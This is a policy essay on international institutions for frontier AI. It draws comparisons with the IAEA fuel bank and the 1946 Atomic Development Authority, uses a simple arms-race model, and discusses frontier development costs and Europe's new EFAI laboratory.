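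The nearest AI equivalent to low enrichment may be a powerful model with filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards robust enough for the general release of a model like Mythos Preview. Filters have to be precise as well as strong, since a legitimate security team may make the same request as a criminal. Anthropic later introduced tiers with looser filters for users whose work it has checked. The Collaborative could do the same, but its staff would have to judge applicants from many countries, some of whom work for rival governments.

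Imitation is one of two ways Ho and colleagues say the technology could leak even if every member uses it properly. They cite Alpaca, a model that Stanford researchers trained on another model's answers in 2023. Keeping the weights on guarded servers does not prevent imitation, because members join to receive the model's answers. The Collaborative could limit the number of questions and watch for suspicious patterns, but strict limits would make access less valuable.

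The other is theft of the weights. Belfield reports that in September 2024 no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. A company at that level could probably stop criminal syndicates or insiders, but stopping a leading state would take stronger protection. Companies have had two years to improve since then. A new international body would have to catch up with them while employing people from many countries and attracting the attention of every major intelligence service.

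Wider membership increases both the benefits and the risks. Glasswing had about 200 partners after its June expansion, but Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Careful checks that are feasible for 200 applicants would be much harder for hundreds of thousands, and a single careless or dishonest organisation could do harm.

### Who could join

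As precautions, Ho and colleagues suggest giving the Collaborative a clear mandate, making sure its members understand the dangers of current and future models well enough to accept limits on what they receive, and restricting the movement of its model weights. They say it might also have to exclude states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or admit only those that have already joined a governance regime.

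A clear mandate would help staff refuse a member's improper request, but it would not protect the servers holding the model's weights. Restricting the weights to a few sites would make them easier to guard but give the host countries power over everyone else's access. The IAEA handled a similar problem by storing its uranium in Kazakhstan and getting Russia to agree to let shipments cross Russian territory without interference. An AI body could likewise look for a neutral host that could protect the weights against the strongest states.

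A more basic problem is that the Collaborative's membership rules may exclude the states most in need of an inducement. In the nuclear case, fear that Iran's enrichment programme would start an arms race in the Middle East helped to revive interest in a fuel bank, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group. Yet a country whose safeguards are in dispute, as Iran's have been, cannot draw on the bank.

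Iran continued to enrich uranium. RFE/RL's *Who Would Take Iran's Uranium?* (2026) reports that the IAEA estimated Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent before American and Israeli air strikes in June 2025. A year later, Iran still regarded the stockpile as leverage in its talks with Washington. Kazakhstan, which hosts the fuel bank, had indicated that it might store the material as part of a wider agreement. Governments were thus negotiating the hardest case outside the bank's standard terms.

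The Collaborative could ease the tension by setting conditions on conduct that any state can meet, rather than excluding states for what they seem likely to do. Even a state with military ambitions would then have something to gain by giving them up. Access could also come in stages, beginning with low-risk services and extending to stronger models as a member builds a record of compliance.

But someone has to check that states meet conditions on their conduct. The fuel bank relies on IAEA inspectors, who had been working for decades before it opened. AI has no comparable inspectorate. Ho and colleagues think that the computing needed for advanced AI may make large projects easier to track, but admit that negotiating verification is "always fraught". Requiring states to join a regime before they get access also creates a problem of sequence, because the Collaborative would be using access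 to persuade them to join. A single agreement could introduce the regime and access together, but negotiators would then have to settle inspections and the distribution of models at the same time.

Some governments may also object to treating access as a reward. Opponents of the fuel bank, reportedly led by India, thought its purpose was to discourage peaceful nuclear technology by labelling it "sensitive". When the IAEA's board approved the bank in 2010, the board and members stressed that the bank would not limit countries' choices about their own fuel production or their treaty right to peaceful nuclear energy. Ho and colleagues propose more demanding terms, which might require a government to give up military uses of AI. Countries that see AI mainly as a means of development could regard such terms as an attempt by the leading powers to preserve their advantage. Anthropic's announcement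 of Glasswing gives them some grounds for suspicion. In it, the company suggests that an independent body joining the public and private sectors might eventually take over such work, but also argues that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology".

Ho and colleagues call the Collaborative's viability as a home for controlled technology "unclear".

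## Developing frontier AI jointly: the Atomic Development Authority as model

Ho and colleagues add that the Collaborative's viability depends on whether it could pursue AI powerful enough to make the world more stable without helping dangerous systems to spread. The Atomic Development Authority, which the United States proposed in 1946, would have faced the same problem with nuclear technology. It was never created, but its designers had to decide what an international body should own, who could veto its decisions and when the leading power should give up its advantage. Ho and colleagues cite a study of the episode, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), by the historian Waqar Zaidi and their co-author Allan Dafoe.

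### What the Authority would have owned

In January 1946 the State Department convened a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, supplied much of the technical reasoning. Historians call the board's work the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state whose committee oversaw it.

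The consultants started from the difficulty of detecting weapons programs. A reactor that generates electricity also produces plutonium, which can go into a bomb. If every country ran its own reactors and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to work out whether a country was using a lawful plant for weapons. The consultants doubted that inspectors could do this reliably, or that able scientists would want a job that consisted only of policing other people's work.

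They therefore proposed to give all the dangerous activities to one international body. The Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium mines and run the plants that enriched uranium or made plutonium. It would also do research on atomic explosives, so that no country could overtake it in secret. Under its licence, countries could still use radioactive isotopes in medicine and run small reactors on fuel treated to make it hard to turn into weapons. (Scientists soon warned that this treatment was a weaker safeguard than the report had implied.)

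Under these rules, a government that built an enrichment plant would be in breach whatever it said the plant was for. The consultants also wanted to spread the Authority's plants among many countries, so that a government that seized the plants on its own soil would gain no monopoly and other governments would have time to respond.

### From the Acheson-Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch changed the proposal before presenting it on 14 June 1946. The consultants had said little about punishment because they expected a violation to serve mainly as a warning. Baruch insisted on swift and certain penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. He also backed away from outright international ownership of mines, and spoke instead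 of the Authority's "dominion" over raw materials.

Both versions let the United States keep its bombs while the Authority was being set up. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making them and dispose of its stock only once a system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, and then discuss controls. He also refused to give up the veto. In December the commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. Negotiations continued for years, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

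The veto was the most visible obstacle but probably not the decisive one. Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945 and had little reason to stop it while only the United States had the weapon. The Authority would also have sent foreign managers and inspectors throughout the Soviet Union, a very closed country. Few American officials were willing to give up the bomb in reliance on a promise, and the navy went ahead with atomic tests in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks. A more generous offer might have shown whether Stalin would bargain, but there is little evidence that he would have accepted one.

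Zaidi and Dafoe draw mixed lessons from the years 1944 to 1951. They find that radical schemes for international control of a dangerous new technology can win broad support, but that this support may be fragile and sometimes cynical. Secrecy hampered the debate. Technical experts mattered a great deal but needed political skill to have any effect. Policy emerged more from muddling through than from a grand strategy.

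An equivalent authority for AI might find chips easier to track than nuclear equipment. Belfield notes that many steps in making advanced AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But in 1946 a single government owned the only working bomb programme, whereas today private companies build most frontier AI. An authority with exclusive rights would have to take over those companies' most valuable work or persuade governments to shut it down.

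The Collaborative would have no such rights. It would have to ease competition while others continued to develop advanced AI, whereas the 1946 planners wanted to end competition over atomic energy by making the Authority its only developer.

### Whether a neutral coalition would calm a race

States may rush AI development because they fear what a rival would do with a decisive lead. The "technologically empowered neutral coalition" that Ho and colleagues imagine could reduce this fear, for instance by giving the losing side tools to defend itself. It could also moderate the power the leading states would otherwise hold. But the coalition would have to be ambitious, responsible and legitimately governed.

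However, a coalition with its own frontier AI might look like one more competitor. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team can improve its chance of winning by skimping on safety. In this model, extra teams can raise the risk of disaster, and so can greater enmity, meaning how much worse a team considers a rival's victory than its own. A neutral coalition could lower enmity but also add a team.

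A simplified version of their model shows how the two effects compete. Suppose a state values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. Hurrying raises its chance of winning from *w* to *w*′, but if it wins after hurrying, its AI causes a disaster with probability *d*. If its rivals remain careful, the state can expect

1 − *e*(1 − *w*) by taking care, and 1 − *e*(1 − *w*′) − *w*′*d* by hurrying.

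Hurrying therefore pays when

*e*(*w*′ − *w*) > *w*′*d*.

The left side is the benefit of being more likely to win, and the right side is the added risk of disaster. The invented figures below assume that hurrying always adds 0.20 to the chance of winning and that *d* is 0.10.

| Situation | *w* | *w*′ | *e* | Benefit of hurrying | Added risk | Hurry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rivals, no coalition | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.070 | Yes |
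| Coalition reassures but does not compete for first place | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.060 | 0.070 | No |
| Coalition reassures equally but also competes | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.3 | 0.060 | 0.053 | Yes |
| Coalition competes but reassures much more | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.053 | No |

In the third case the reassurance is as strong as in the second, but the state hurries again. With three competitors it is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer the consequences of its own carelessness. The fourth case shows that a competing coalition can still help if rivals trust it enough.

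This suggests that the Collaborative should stay close behind the frontier without trying to lead. It would need AI good enough to protect the losing side, and rivals would have to believe that it would not try to overtake them. This position would be hard to hold, because a coalition close enough to the frontier to protect anyone would struggle to prove that it did not intend to win. The model also leaves out the possibility that the coalition is careless or that someone steals its work.

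Neutrality is also a problem, because most countries with the money and talent to build frontier AI have allies. The Chinese government is unlikely to regard a coalition of America's military partners as neutral, however carefully the founders write its charter. Including both American and Chinese partners would make the claim to neutrality more believable, but it would also bring back the disputes over vetoes and inspection that divided the powers in 1946.

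### Later designs for joint development

Since 2023, other authors have proposed bodies that differ from the Collaborative in who may join, whether anyone else may develop frontier AI, and who is in charge.

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a monopoly like the one planned for the Atomic Development Authority in 1946. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Members would support it collectively and share the benefits fairly. Companies could still build narrow systems for particular tasks, much as countries could have kept their medical isotopes under the 1946 plan.

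If the moratorium held, a consortium of this kind would not add another competitor. Getting the leading states to accept it would be difficult, and Hausenloy and colleagues expressly set aside political feasibility and the detailed rules for enforcement. Someone would also have to draw the line between advanced and permitted AI. Regulators have often used training compute as a rough guide. Belfield describes a common threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which governments would raise over time so that it covered only a few frontier systems. Maintaining a monopoly on dangerous capabilities might instead require lowering the threshold, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute.

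Belfield himself instead favours a public-private partnership that the United States would lead with its allies. Governments and companies would start with a pilot project, increase their investment as they learned from it, and later bring in the remaining frontier projects. The partnership would thus approach a monopoly among allies in stages, and would seek agreements with adversaries only at the end. Belfield argues that it could be more legitimate, more secure and less adversarial than projects run by large technology companies or by one state.

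The case for preferring the partnership to a purely national project is persuasive, since allies would have some say and could object to dangerous plans. But only the allies would see the partnership as neutral. China would probably see it as a larger and better-funded American project, and the model above suggests that China might then hurry. Leaving agreements with adversaries until the end also repeats the sequence that Gromyko rejected, in which the leading side secures its position before negotiating.

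*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) comes closest to the neutral coalition, because its "bridge powers" are countries that have substantial resources but trail the United States and China. They could begin without either superpower's permission, as long as they could still buy chips. Their main difficulty would be catching up, and because they would have no monopoly, their project could become another competitor.

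### What frontier development costs

In 2023 Ho and colleagues cited Anthropic's reported $5 billion plan as an example of what it costs to stay at the frontier. Companies have since greatly increased their spending. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has estimated that a European "CERN for AI" would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years.

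| Estimate | Amount | Average per year | What the money would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reported plan, 2023 | $5 billion over four years | $1.25 billion | One start-up's effort to compete with OpenAI |
| "CERN for AI" | €30–35 billion over three years | €10–12 billion | A new public institution in Europe |
| Four American companies, 2026 | Up to $740 billion | $740 billion | Buildings and equipment for all their businesses |

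These figures measure different things. Much of the $740 billion will pay for data centres that serve customers or rent computing to other companies, and Amazon's share also includes warehouses. A joint laboratory would therefore not need $740 billion a year to train a competitive model, but it would have to pay salaries, and capital spending leaves out most salaries. The companies can also spread the cost of their computers over millions of customers, while a laboratory without products would depend on its funders.

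Belfield expected frontier training runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars. By 2030, he wrote, a run could use 10,000 times the computing power behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The data centre would draw about five gigawatts, about the output of the largest nuclear power plants, and the cumulative investment would reach hundreds of billions. Belfield argued for a joint project partly because he thought almost no company could afford this. The 2026 spending plans weaken that argument, because a few companies can evidently raise such sums. Most governments still cannot, and for them the case for pooling money is stronger than it was in 2023.

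Gressani's *Le prix de l'indépendance à l'âge de l'IA* (2026) presents calculations from a "plan Prométhée" according to which France could still finance a frontier laboratory alone. A coalition could save money by staying behind the leaders. Ho and colleagues cite estimates of falling compute costs under which a laboratory two years behind would pay about a tenth as much for a comparable training run. A two-year lag may suit a body that wants to spread useful technology, but it is a long one for a body that hopes to protect those who lose a race.

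### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026 seven countries launched a joint laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), in Paris. According to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the founders are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, working with the European Commission. They plan to combine public computing capacity with private investment.

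Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that the laboratory will be non-profit and that private partners have promised €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027. If the larger sum includes the private pledges, they make up roughly four-fifths of it. The public funding is less certain because, according to *IA*, an article in Luxembourg's Paperjam, the seven states have not yet decided what each will contribute.

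Even if the whole €1 billion is for the first five years, it comes to about €200 million a year. The "CERN for AI" would cost at least fifty times as much. EFAI's founders may need less because they do not have to buy all their computers and may be aiming at something other than the largest models. Telecompaper describes the laboratory's subject as frontier models, while Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) stresses new AI architectures, such as models of the physical world. That would be a sensible choice for a laboratory that cannot outspend its rivals, though a new architecture might not work.

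Le Fil IA also gives a figure of 100 million GPU-hours a year, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip. Software agents wrote that article from a FrenchWeb report, and no person checked it before publication, so the number is provisional. A year has 8,760 hours. If the figure is right, the computing time equals

100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400 chips running all year.

That would be a large resource for academic researchers but small compared with Europe's planned AI "gigafactories", computing centres for training very large models. The European Commission (2025) expected each to have around 100,000 latest-generation chips, almost nine times as many. It announced four gigafactories and called the scheme "akin to a CERN for AI", although the centres would supply computing to many users rather than form a single laboratory. *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*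 (Euronews, 2026) reported that the plan had grown to seven by July 2026. EFAI could become much stronger if its researchers got a substantial share of that capacity.

EFAI resembles the Collaborative in form, since several governments and private partners are pooling their resources, but its purpose is different. The French presidency presents it as a project for "sovereign" European research, and Telecompaper says its founders want to rely less on American and Chinese providers. The announced aims do not include buying AI for poorer countries or offering access in return for safety commitments. If the laboratory publishes its work openly, people elsewhere may benefit, but they will have no say in what it studies.

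EFAI is also a poor candidate for a neutral coalition. All seven founders belong to NATO, and European leaders describe their wider AI effort as a contest. President Macron said at the close of the Paris conference that "we can win this race and we want to win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and that Europe should invest where dependence was most dangerous. But these arguments are mainly about industry and supply, and a laboratory of EFAI's size is unlikely to frighten either superpower into rushing its own AI development.

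Still, a government that fears dependence may not want to slow down even when its competitors suggest it. In September 2026, leading American AI companies called for slowing AI research and development. The German government, soon to be one of EFAI's founders, responded sceptically, according to *Bundesregierung gegen Drosselung der KI-Entwicklung in Europa* (2026).
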